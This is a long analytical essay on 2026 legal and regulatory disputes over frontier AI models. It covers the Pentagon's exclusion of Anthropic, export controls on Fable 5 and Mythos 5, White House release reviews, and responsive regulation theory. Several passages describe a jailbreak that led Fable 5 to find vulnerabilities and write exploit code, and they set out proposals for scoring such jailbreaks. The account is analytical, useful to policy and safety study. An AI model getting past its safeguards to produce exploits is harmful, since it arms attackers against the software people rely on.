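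The majority agreed with Lin that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but it found no causal link between the two. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces Katsas's argument, which is mostly about timing. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had responded by giving it a contract. The Pentagon kept negotiating when Amodei published his January essay, and acted only after the company finally refused the "all lawful uses" term. Katsas granted that Hegseth's post contained "pungent statements", but read it as a complaint about that refusal.

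The timing can't show whether the Pentagon was reacting to Anthropic's refusal or to its public criticism, because Amodei's statement of February 26 contained both. The history Katsas recounts shows that general advocacy for AI safety hadn't provoked the Pentagon, but Lin made the narrower finding that Anthropic angered officials by airing this particular dispute in public. Michael's complaints about the press support her finding and are hard to explain as a concern about contract terms.

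The majority was also more forgiving about notice. The government-wide statute normally entitles a supplier to notice and a chance to respond before an exclusion. An agency head can postpone both if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, but must then provide them as soon as practicable. Hegseth excluded Anthropic before providing either. The company received a notice on March 4 and the full written determination on March 19, ten days after it had sued. The majority saw no violation of due process, because the Pentagon had promptly explained its decision and then given Anthropic a fair opportunity to contest it.

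Anthropic had argued that the claim of urgency conflicted with the Pentagon's demand that it keep supplying Claude for up to six months. A military might well need months to replace a system it no longer trusts, but that doesn't seem to explain why the Pentagon couldn't have spent a few days of that time hearing the company's side.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that the statute didn't authorise the exclusion, so she didn't need to decide the First Amendment question. At oral argument in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of maliciousness by Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Those remarks suggest that, unlike the majority, she thought the statute required some ill will.

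### What a contractor can now refuse

Both rulings can stand because they concern different government actions. Under the government-wide statute, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. It may not rely on the military statute or forbid its contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Civilian agencies may not carry out Trump's order, though each may still choose another supplier in the ordinary way.

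The courts' accounts of the government's motive are much harder to reconcile. Neither court has to follow the other, so the next company in Anthropic's position can't be sure which account would prevail. The company can safely criticise the government in general terms, because both courts treated such advocacy as protected. It can also turn down a contract term if it is willing to lose the contract. But if it refuses a term the Pentagon considers essential, and its product has restrictions built in, it may also be excluded from other companies' work for the Pentagon. If it explains the refusal in public, the government can say it was responding only to the refusal.

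Lin's ruling gives such a company only limited protection from a designation. A future Secretary could use the government-wide statute instead of the military one. The government-wide statute doesn't require an "adversary," and any challenge under it goes to the D.C. Circuit. Civilian agency heads can use it too. The clearest gain for contractors is that an agency can't use a dispute over its own contract to cut a supplier off from unrelated private business.

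Either ruling could still change. On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. Anthropic argues that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that the decision conflicts with Lin's ruling and with earlier precedent. The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicts that the full court will probably agree to hear it, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. An appeal from Lin's final judgment would go to the Ninth Circuit, which need not follow the D.C. Circuit's view of the government's motives.

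Neither court decided whether Anthropic's two use limits were sound. Lin didn't need to decide whether Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, because the sanctions would have been unlawful retaliation even if Anthropic was wrong about that. The D.C. Circuit left it to the Secretary to weigh the risks of a new technology, and did not find that such weapons would be safe. No judge ruled on Amodei's warning about purchased data.

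## How did the White House come to restrict the release of new models?

The White House's involvement in model releases began with a limit Anthropic set for itself. In April 2026, while fighting the Pentagon in court, the company gave Mythos Preview to only about 50 partners, so that they could find and fix vulnerabilities in their own software before attackers had a comparable tool.

Federal agencies soon asked to join, even though the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic, the model's maker. The Office of Management and Budget told them it was looking into whether they could, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. The Energy and Treasury departments help protect the power grid and the financial system, and Mythos could show them where companies and local governments were vulnerable. One official said every agency except the Department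 of War wanted to use Anthropic. Another accused the company of "fear tactics" and complained that its warnings about hacking were winning it support in the government.

Anthropic then proposed to widen access to about 120 organisations, and the White House objected, reportedly on the grounds that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve them all. According to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, the company replied that "Compute is not a constraint" and said it was discussing additional partners with the government. A shortage of servers would normally be the supplier's problem, so perhaps officials worried that new customers would slow the service for the agencies that had started testing the model. The White House was now taking a position on who should have a commercial product, without a published rule to base it on.

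### The executive order of June 2

By early May, officials were planning an executive order. Some wanted the government to see new models first but not have the power to block their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Trump was due to sign a broad version on May 21 but put it off because he disliked "certain aspects". Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, links the delay to reported calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, and other technology leaders. The original draft had asked for access up to 90 days before release, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). The order Trump signed on June 2 asked for 30 days.

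The signed order says only that developers "would be able to" use the review scheme and help officials choose the trusted partners who get a covered frontier model early. In the text that the White House published, the 30 days come before those partners get the model, although news reports often describe them as a review before its release. The public could wait considerably longer, since the order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves. The order also doesn't say what happens if officials dislike what they find.

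Other provisions suggest that the extra time is for strengthening defenses against cyberattacks. The order directed agencies to set up a clearinghouse with the AI industry to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. It also directed them to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

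The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But a later clause preserves any "authority granted by law to an executive department or agency", so agencies kept any licensing powers they already had under other laws. The Commerce Department has such powers over exports, and it used them on Anthropic ten days later.

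### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the general public, with filters that block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic said that its own teams, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to get past those safeguards.

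At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that put both models under export controls. The letter required a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the models, with penalties for non-compliance, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). An administration official said the government had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

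Export rules can cover people inside the United States, because giving a foreign national access to controlled technology may count as a "deemed export". The ban therefore applied to foreign nationals living in the country, including Anthropic's foreign employees. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic's statement identified the legal basis only as "national security authorities".

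The letter didn't bar Americans from using the models, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The company therefore cut off access for everyone.

The government's evidence was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The official who spoke to Axios said a company had jailbroken Mythos, but this was probably the same finding, since Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with more safeguards. Anthropic said on June 12 that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of the problem. As Anthropic understood it, the technique mainly involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws.

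Anthropic gave a fuller account after two weeks of work with Amazon and the government. The technique had led Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested, even its own Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

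These were Anthropic's own tests, and it badly wanted the controls lifted. But it also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, had examined the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic would have been reckless to misreport the view of the department that had just restricted its models.

Officials gave two accounts of what would end the restriction. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay restricted until the government had secured its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. According to InfoQ (2026), Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the safety issue and return Fable to general release as soon as possible. Anthropic could work on the safety issue but could not control how quickly the government secured its systems.

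Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also interrupts harmless coding work more often. On June 26 the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

DW reported that the government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to several conditions, including proactively detecting and addressing security risks, citing a letter from Lutnick that Reuters had seen. Anthropic separately announced that it would give the government expanded early access to major new models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. If the company's tests are right, the new filter fixed a fairly unimportant vulnerability, and the government gained more from these commitments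 than from the filter.

### The request to OpenAI

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small set of government-approved partners. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*). On June 24, Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, and wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

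Altman told his staff the next day that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", according to The Information. OpenAI's public announcement used softer wording, saying that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Altman's wording suggests that officials could reject individual customers, although they had this power only because OpenAI had agreed to it.

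Altman also wrote in his memo that this was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad, but the company accepted it as the best route to a wide release within weeks.

Both sides can cite OpenAI's own test results. Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a benchmark of exploiting software flaws, while generating about a third as much output. When OpenAI tested Sol on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it didn't produce a complete working attack on its own.

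CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given the company permission to proceed, as reported in *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI made the model generally available on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official disputed the Axios report, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

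As the official said, nobody had ordered OpenAI to do anything. But less than two weeks before the request, the Commerce Department had forced a competitor's models off the market, reportedly after the competitor declined to pause. OpenAI had good reason to expect trouble if it refused, and Altman told staff that cooperating was the best way to get the model widely released as soon as possible.

The request to OpenAI also bears on why the government had acted against Anthropic. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the June directive as another attempt to punish the company. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, said he couldn't tell whether it was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about national security. The administration's concern about GPT-5.6 makes hawkishness more plausible, since OpenAI had no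 comparable feud with the Pentagon. Still, the government gave Anthropic an order and OpenAI only a request. That may be because Anthropic had already released its models, though its earlier feud with the Pentagon probably contributed.

### The unpublished framework

The executive order gave agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. On August 3 a White House official said the framework was complete but wouldn't reveal its contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the order classifies the cyber tests and the threshold, but not the framework. The official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

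People briefed on meetings with industry the next day revealed some of the framework's contents. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It calls for models under review to be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from several agencies take part in the review and encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

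The reported definition differs from the one in the order, which is about cyber capabilities and makes no exception for open models (those that anyone can download and run). An open model as good at hacking as Mythos could meet the order's definition and still fall outside the framework, even though its developer couldn't recall it after release. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open models.

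People on different sides of the debate over AI regulation objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favours enforceable federal rules, said in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that the framework, which it called a "rulebook" for protecting the public, wouldn't work if only tech companies knew what was in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears overregulation, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". Semafor also reported industry concern that firms left out of the briefings might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

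By mid-October the framework was still unpublished. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders didn't know about it, including which models it covers and whether it prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Astra and the autumn releases

The next major delay was OpenAI's own decision. On August 7 the company said it couldn't rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached "critical" cyber capability, the level at which its internal safety policy requires stronger safeguards. It slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay (*Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

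OpenAI concluded on September 1 that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explained that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI limited full use of these abilities to a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

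Astra's general release came on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes its protections against harmful cyber activity as significantly stronger. Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra beforehand. He called the review productive and said it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it" (Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026)).

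Anthropic had launched its own upgrades two days earlier. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 was generally available, while Mythos 5.1 went only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Neither company's September launch led to a public clash like the one in June. By then both labs were restricting their models' most dangerous capabilities themselves and working more closely with the government, so officials had less reason to intervene openly.

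Of all the interventions between April and September, only the June 12 directive was a binding order.

| Model | What officials requested | What the government ordered | What the lab chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | No expansion to about 120 organisations | Nothing | To start with about 50 partners |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A pause in the release, by an official's account | A licence requirement covering all foreign nationals | To release the models, and later to cut off Americans too because it couldn't check nationality |
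| GPT-5.6 | A preview limited to approved partners | Nothing | To agree, while objecting to the process as a long-term default |
| Astra | A voluntary review before release | Nothing | To take part, slow development and restrict the full cyber abilities |

### Were the interventions justified?

The case for intervening begins with the models' ability to find software flaws. InfoQ reported in June that Mythos had found 23,019 software issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity. Checking and repairing each serious issue and distributing the fix takes longer than finding it. If the model is available to everyone, attackers can search the same software while the repairs are under way. A lab can later withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but attackers will still know about any flaws they have already found. Giving defenders a few weeks' head start therefore has some value, and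 both labs have accepted this by staggering releases themselves.

The head start lasts only until someone else releases a comparable model. Two security evaluations found that Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Restrictions also keep the model from defenders who aren't among the chosen partners. The June directive was especially clumsy because it shut out allied countries and, in practice, Americans too. Ball found it absurd that an administration willing to export advanced AI chips to China would bar the British from using America's best models.

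Anthropic's own publicity gave officials some reason to be alarmed. It had said that Mythos was too dangerous for broad release, and then told the public that safeguards made Fable 5 acceptable. A report that somebody had got past those safeguards would worry anyone who had taken the first claim seriously. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus was more critical of the company, saying that when a company keeps calling its product a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". A short hold while experts checked the Amazon report would have been defensible, but 18 days of controls are harder to justify because, according to Anthropic's evidence, the technique produced nothing a user couldn't get from older models.

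The government's authority was also unclear, because the government had published no standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before it may withdraw a model. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a transparent process set out in statute. It argued that applying the June standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because every lab's safeguards have narrow weaknesses.

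Anthropic has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a way to score jailbreaks. Its proposal would score a technique on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to discover. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first criterion. The companies drafting the standard would be affected by it, but the proposal at least gives officials something specific to dispute.

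The delays were short, at under three weeks for Fable 5 and about two for GPT-5.6, but the uncertainty may do more harm. Sacks warned that it was dangerous to depart from the administration's pro-innovation strategy in a race with China, and the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the interventions "hugely bearish" for investors. Mark Pincus, who has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, supports clear regulation but said "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

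There are good reasons to classify the test questions. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI startup, suggested that labs could try to "game" the benchmarks used to regulate them, and a detailed public test of hacking ability might also help hackers. Neither concern explains why the government can't publish how long a review takes, which officials conduct it or how they choose trusted partners.

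## What does responsive regulation theory say about such disputes?

In June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to restrict its models but only asked OpenAI to do so, and both labs complied. Responsive regulation is a theory about how officials get businesses to obey the law, and its central problem is when to ask and when to punish. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) proposed that a regulator should start with persuasion, escalate step by step if the firm doesn't cooperate, and ease off when it does.

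Responsive regulation theory grew out of a long debate between people who thought companies obey only under threat and people who thought persuasion was enough. The theory holds that each side was right about some executives some of the time, since the same manager may care about profit in one meeting and good citizenship in the next. Profit-seekers will exploit a regulator who only persuades, but a regulator who relies mostly on punishment insults managers who meant to comply anyway and gives them a reason to fight.

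### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite draw the regulator's options as a pyramid. Their example, which would suit workplace safety or nursing homes, has six levels, starting from the bottom:

1. Persuasion: an inspector explains the problem and coaxes the firm to fix it.
2. A warning letter.
3. A civil penalty, such as a fine.
4. Criminal prosecution.
5. Temporary closure or suspension of the firm's licence.
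6. Permanent loss of the licence, which puts the firm out of business.

The width of each level of the enforcement pyramid represents how much enforcement happens there, so most cases should end at the bottom with a conversation. The higher levels are for firms that conversation doesn't persuade. Fines and prosecution give a calculating firm a financial reason to comply. Closure is for a firm that responds to neither duty nor money. Some regulators told Braithwaite about nursing-home owners who resented government instructions so much that they let the government shut them down.

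A second pyramid applies to a whole industry. It begins with self-regulation and moves up to "enforced self-regulation", in which firms write their own rules and the state approves them, then enforces them if the firms don't. The next two levels are ordinary government rules, first with discretionary punishment and then with automatic punishment. Frontier labs' own safety policies belong at the base of this pyramid. The June executive order's voluntary reviews are perhaps half a step up, because officials take part but nobody has to submit a model.

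### Why a severe sanction should exist and stay in the background

A regulator whose only sanction is closure has trouble using it. If a broadcasting agency can punish a television station only by taking it off the air, the station knows the agency won't do so over a minor offence, and can ignore its warnings. The middle levels of the pyramid solve this problem by giving the regulator a proportionate response to each offence.

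The top level of the enforcement pyramid matters even if the regulator rarely uses it. A firm might be able to afford a fine, but it has to consider what will happen if it keeps refusing to comply. Without escalation, a firm can also profit from stalling, since negotiation postpones the cost of compliance and may reduce it. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore expect that adding a more severe sanction at the top will allow regulators to resolve more cases at the bottom.

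In responsive regulation theory, a "benign big gun" is a regulator with enormous powers that it hardly ever uses. The term comes from a study of 96 Australian agencies, which identified a group that fit this description. For example, the Reserve Bank could take over banks, and the Broadcasting Tribunal could revoke licences, but observers described the Tribunal's method as "regulation by raised eyebrows". The study found that great power and mild enforcement often go together. It didn't measure how well the agencies achieved their goals, so it doesn't show that the combination works.

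Ayres and Braithwaite want the regulator's power to be "threatening but never threatened". They imagine a taxpayer, Smith, who has made an honest mistake on his return. If the auditor treats him as a cheat and threatens a penalty, Smith starts thinking about how to win rather than what he owes. If the auditor assumes that he misunderstood the law, he is more likely to apologise and pay. They support this with psychology experiments in which people who attributed their good behaviour to a reward or punishment were less likely to adopt the values behind it. Many of the subjects were children and college students, so the results are weak evidence of how a large company with lawyers and shareholders would respond.

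Braithwaite gave similar advice in a 2011 essay, *The Essence of Responsive Regulation*. A post by IIRP, a graduate school for restorative practices, draws on the essay and recommends that officials "roll with resistance". This means listening and helping the other side find its own reasons to change, while making clear that officials will stay with the problem until it is solved.

The theory also includes legal safeguards. Ayres and Braithwaite say a regulator should give plenty of warning and enough time to comply before each escalation. They want legislators to set the maximum sanctions and the offences they apply to, and independent courts to hear appeals. They would also give a public-interest group a seat in the negotiations, which they call tripartism.

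### The game between regulator and firm

The case for meeting cooperation with cooperation also has a mathematical basis. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) modelled enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate, but each is tempted to take advantage of the other.

Scholz illustrated it with two pollution cases in California. In one, a company and its regulator agreed on a change to the production process that cut emissions by roughly 100 tons a year and cost the company perhaps $2 million. In the other, they fought in court over a legally required filter, which cut at most 75 tons and probably cost the company more than $3 million. Cooperation was better for both sides but also risky. Under Scholz's hypothetical figures, the company could have misled a trusting regulator and spent only $1 million.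 The regulator could have accepted the company's voluntary improvements and then demanded the filter anyway.

Simpler numbers make the logic easier to follow. Suppose that in each round a player receives:

- 5 for exploiting a player who cooperates
- 3 if both cooperate
- 1 if both fight
- 0 for cooperating with a player who exploits it

In a single round, a firm does better by evading the rules whatever the regulator does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the regulator is lenient, and 1 instead of 0 if the regulator is harsh. The regulator faces the same payoffs, so it does better by being harsh. Both therefore get 1, when they could have had 3 if the firm had complied and the regulator had been lenient.

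Repetition can change this. Suppose the regulator plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying whatever the firm did in the previous round. Let *w* be the weight that the firm gives to the next round compared with the present one. The firm's three simplest strategies are then worth:

- Always comply: 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*)
- Always evade: 5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*)
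- Alternate, starting with evasion: 5 + 0 + 5*w*² + … = 5/(1 − *w*²)

Complying is at least as good as always evading if *w* is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half. It is at least as good as alternating if *w* is at least (5 − 3)/(3 − 0), or two thirds. Both conditions must hold for the firm to have no reason to prefer either kind of cheating, so the higher threshold applies. Scholz relied on the political scientist Robert Axelrod's finding that if neither of these strategies does better against tit-for-tat than steady cooperation, no other strategy does either.

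| Weight on the next round | Always comply | Alternate | Always evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15.00 | 13.89 | 9.00 |
| 0.6 | 7.50 | 7.81 | 6.50 |
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 5.21 | 5.25 |

Scholz calculates the weight by multiplying how much the firm values future money by how likely it thinks another round is. He estimated the first factor at 0.8 for a typical industrial company. With the payoffs above, such a company would cooperate only if it thought the chance of another round was at least five in six. If it put the chance at three in four, the weight would be 0.6, and cheating every other round would pay slightly better than cooperating.

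Several features of the 2026 disputes can lower this weight:

- **Deadlines.** If a player believes that the current round is the last, the weight is zero. If both players know in advance which round will be the last, they have less reason to cooperate in the rounds before it too.
- **Replaceable vendors.** A customer with several suppliers to choose from may not expect many more rounds with any one of them. The supplier knows this, and can't count on a concession today earning it better treatment later.
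- **Short official tenures.** An official who will soon leave gains little from a good relationship with a firm, and the firm can't be sure that the next official will honour an informal understanding.

The study of Australian agencies fits this account. Agencies tended to be more cooperative when they dealt with few companies in a single industry, and when the same inspectors kept visiting the same firms. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that these conditions also make regulatory capture easier.

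Cooperation depends on the payoffs as well as the weight firms place on the future. If the reward for exploiting the other side fell from 5 to 4, the threshold for that weight would drop from two thirds to one third. A modest penalty can therefore sustain cooperation among firms that don't look very far ahead.

Tit-for-tat also depends on forgiveness. A firm that has cheated and then makes peace gets 0 for one round while the regulator punishes it, then 3 in every later round. If each round counts 0.8 times as much as the one before, making peace is worth 12 and continuing to fight is worth 5. If the regulator never forgives, making peace is worth nothing and the firm may as well keep fighting.

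### What tests of the theory found

Much of the early evidence came from nursing homes. Braithwaite and his colleagues accompanied inspectors in the United States and Australia, watched them negotiate, and interviewed managers and staff. Even where regulators never prosecuted anyone, for-profit homes often agreed to expensive improvements, and managers said they did so because it was the law or because it was best for the residents. Friendly inspectors also learned more. On most visits, at least one staff member gave them a useful tip, which they could use against a home that deserved tougher treatment.

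This fieldwork is good evidence that executives have mixed motives, but Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that it can't show how common each motive is. It also can't show whether a nursing home would have behaved differently under another style of enforcement.

Australian competition law provided a more direct test. In Nielsen and Parker's *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* (2009), firms described how the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) had reacted to them, and how they had reacted in turn, over the course of an investigation. The results were lukewarm:

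- The ACCC rarely played tit-for-tat, as far as firms could tell.
- Where it did, there was a little evidence that firms behaved better, but none that their attitudes improved.
- A "restorative justice" version of responsive regulation had the opposite pattern, with clearer effects on attitudes but none on behaviour.

*The Fels Effect* (Parker and Nielsen, 2011) is especially relevant to public disputes because Allan Fels, who chaired the ACCC, was famous for using the media against companies. Fels argued that publicity frightened potential offenders and protected the agency from lobbying behind closed doors. Business critics called it trial by media. The paper draws on a survey sent to 2,321 of Australia's largest businesses shortly after Fels retired, of which 999 replied.

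About 46 percent of the companies they classified saw the ACCC as threatening but not very fair. Another 35 percent saw it as fair but not very threatening, and only 19 percent saw it as both threatening and fair. Companies in the last group took about as many practical steps to comply as those that merely felt threatened, and they had better attitudes towards the law. Companies that found the ACCC fair but unthreatening did less to comply, and their attitudes were no better.

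These findings support combining toughness with fairness, and suggest that few companies will see a regulator as both tough and fair even when it tries to be. But the companies reported on themselves, and a survey at one point in time can't establish that their opinion of the ACCC caused their behaviour. A company's resources also predicted its compliance practices better than its opinion of the regulator did.

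### When firms don't accept the rule

Responsive regulation assumes that a regulator can appeal to a firm's sense of responsibility, which is difficult if the firm sees nothing wrong with what it did. *The "Compliance" Trap* (Parker, 2006) examined this problem through four Australian Competition and Consumer Commission cases against cartels, groups of companies that secretly fix prices or divide up a market. Parker chose cases that participants considered successes, so any problems in them were probably worse in other cases.

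The ACCC had already run into a "deterrence trap". A penalty large enough to outweigh a cartel's profits may bankrupt the company and hurt innocent employees, while a penalty the company can afford may be too small to deter it. In one case, the cartel's estimated profits were more than 50 times the penalties. The ACCC compensated with long investigations and bad publicity, and by insisting that the conduct was morally wrong.

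This put pressure on companies without necessarily persuading them. The ACCC first suggested that the freight company TNT pay A$23 million, and they settled in a single afternoon for A$6 million. TNT then said it had withdrawn its defence "purely for commercial reasons" and did not accept that it was guilty. A person involved in the case told Parker that weekly newspaper stories about the litigation may have been a bigger incentive to settle than the cost of litigating.

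Parker describes a "compliance trap" that can arise when a law lacks broad political and moral support. Companies are then likely to see moral condemnation as unfair, their commitment to the law weakens, and large companies lobby the government to rein in the regulator. The regulator can avoid this by enforcing the law softly, but then it achieves little. In Parker's view, the regulator can't escape the trap by improving its technique and needs outside political support. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) offers a similar hypothesis, that tit-for-tat is likely to succeed only where the regulator can bring the law and people's moral views into line.

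In *Really responsive regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2008) argue that a regulator should not choose its response based only on whether a firm cooperates. It should also consider how the firm understands its situation, what other institutions are doing, whether its own tools work against each other, and how well its whole approach is performing, and adjust as these change. Braithwaite came to a similar view, writing in *Responsive Excellence* (2015) that a regulator must respond to "the entire environment" in which it operates, including consumers and other stakeholders.

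### The Pentagon dispute

Responsive regulation fits the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic poorly. The theory is about officials who enforce a public rule, but the Pentagon was a customer that wanted its supplier to drop a restriction. No law required Anthropic to sell Claude for every lawful use, so its refusal wasn't an offence that the Pentagon could answer with a proportionate penalty.

The lack of an agreed rule also undermines tit-for-tat, which works only if both players can tell cooperation from defection. Anthropic could reasonably regard its offer to keep serving the military under two restrictions as cooperation. The Pentagon saw the same offer as a refusal, made worse by Amodei's public statement. If each side believes that the other defected first, both will retaliate and feel justified.

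Anthropic was in one respect in the regulator's position, because it had a published policy to enforce. It has a small enforcement pyramid for ordinary customers and can warn them, slow their access or cut them off. With Claude Gov it could only object or end the contract. It had much the same problem as the broadcasting agency that can punish a station only by shutting it down.

The Pentagon began with persuasion, with Michael and Amodei exchanging drafts for three months. But it issued a formal designation about a week after Hegseth met with Amodei. It could have let the contract lapse, or moved sensitive work to another lab while keeping Claude for other work. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) cautions that not every escalation applies Ayres and Braithwaite's theory, and this one skipped the middle steps of the pyramid. Lin faulted the Pentagon for neglecting the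 military statute's rule about less intrusive measures, which follows the same logic as the pyramid.

Hegseth also put the threat in the foreground, with a deadline and a choice of punishments. Ayres and Braithwaite would expect a firm that sees itself as acting on principle to resist such a threat, and Amodei's refusal on grounds of conscience two days later fits that prediction. But this is weak evidence for their theory, because Anthropic had kept the two limits through three months of polite negotiation and might have refused a gentler final offer too.

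The game helps to explain why neither side gave way for the sake of the relationship. The Pentagon could turn to OpenAI, xAI and Google, so it could put a low weight on future rounds with Anthropic. Anthropic had little assurance that a customer with so many alternatives would reciprocate a concession. But the Pentagon couldn't replace Claude immediately and would depend on it over the following months, which may be one reason Michael was still sending drafts on March 4.

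Ayres and Braithwaite also warn that an agency can lose its "image of invincibility" if a court strikes down one of its severe sanctions. Lin's rulings damaged that image, and the D.C. Circuit's decision restored some of it. Other labs now know that the Pentagon can exclude them from defence work, but also that Hegseth claimed more power than he had.

### The disputes over model releases

The theory fits the release limits better, where officials were acting more like regulators. If the administration's account is right, its treatment of Fable 5 was close to tit-for-tat. Officials asked Anthropic to pause the release, imposed export controls when it declined, and lifted them after it made commitments.

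Anthropic helped carry out its own punishment by training a new filter and promising computing power for government research. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend such arrangements because they make severe sanctions cheaper to use. Their example is the American securities regulator, which persuaded companies accused of misconduct to pay for independent investigations of themselves.

But a licence requirement was a very large step up from a request, and a lab can't respond sensibly to escalation without a published standard for what counts as compliance.

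The request to OpenAI belongs at the bottom of the enforcement pyramid, where regulators rely on persuasion. Officials did not need to threaten the company, because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. They used informal pressure, backed by the severe sanction of export controls.

The conditions for repeated cooperation were also better than in the Pentagon dispute. Only a few companies make frontier models, they release new ones every few months, and the government can't replace the labs it wants to regulate. OpenAI needed officials' goodwill for Astra within weeks of releasing GPT-5.6. Such a company should care a lot about its next dealings with officials, and OpenAI's willingness to submit Astra for review suggests that it did.

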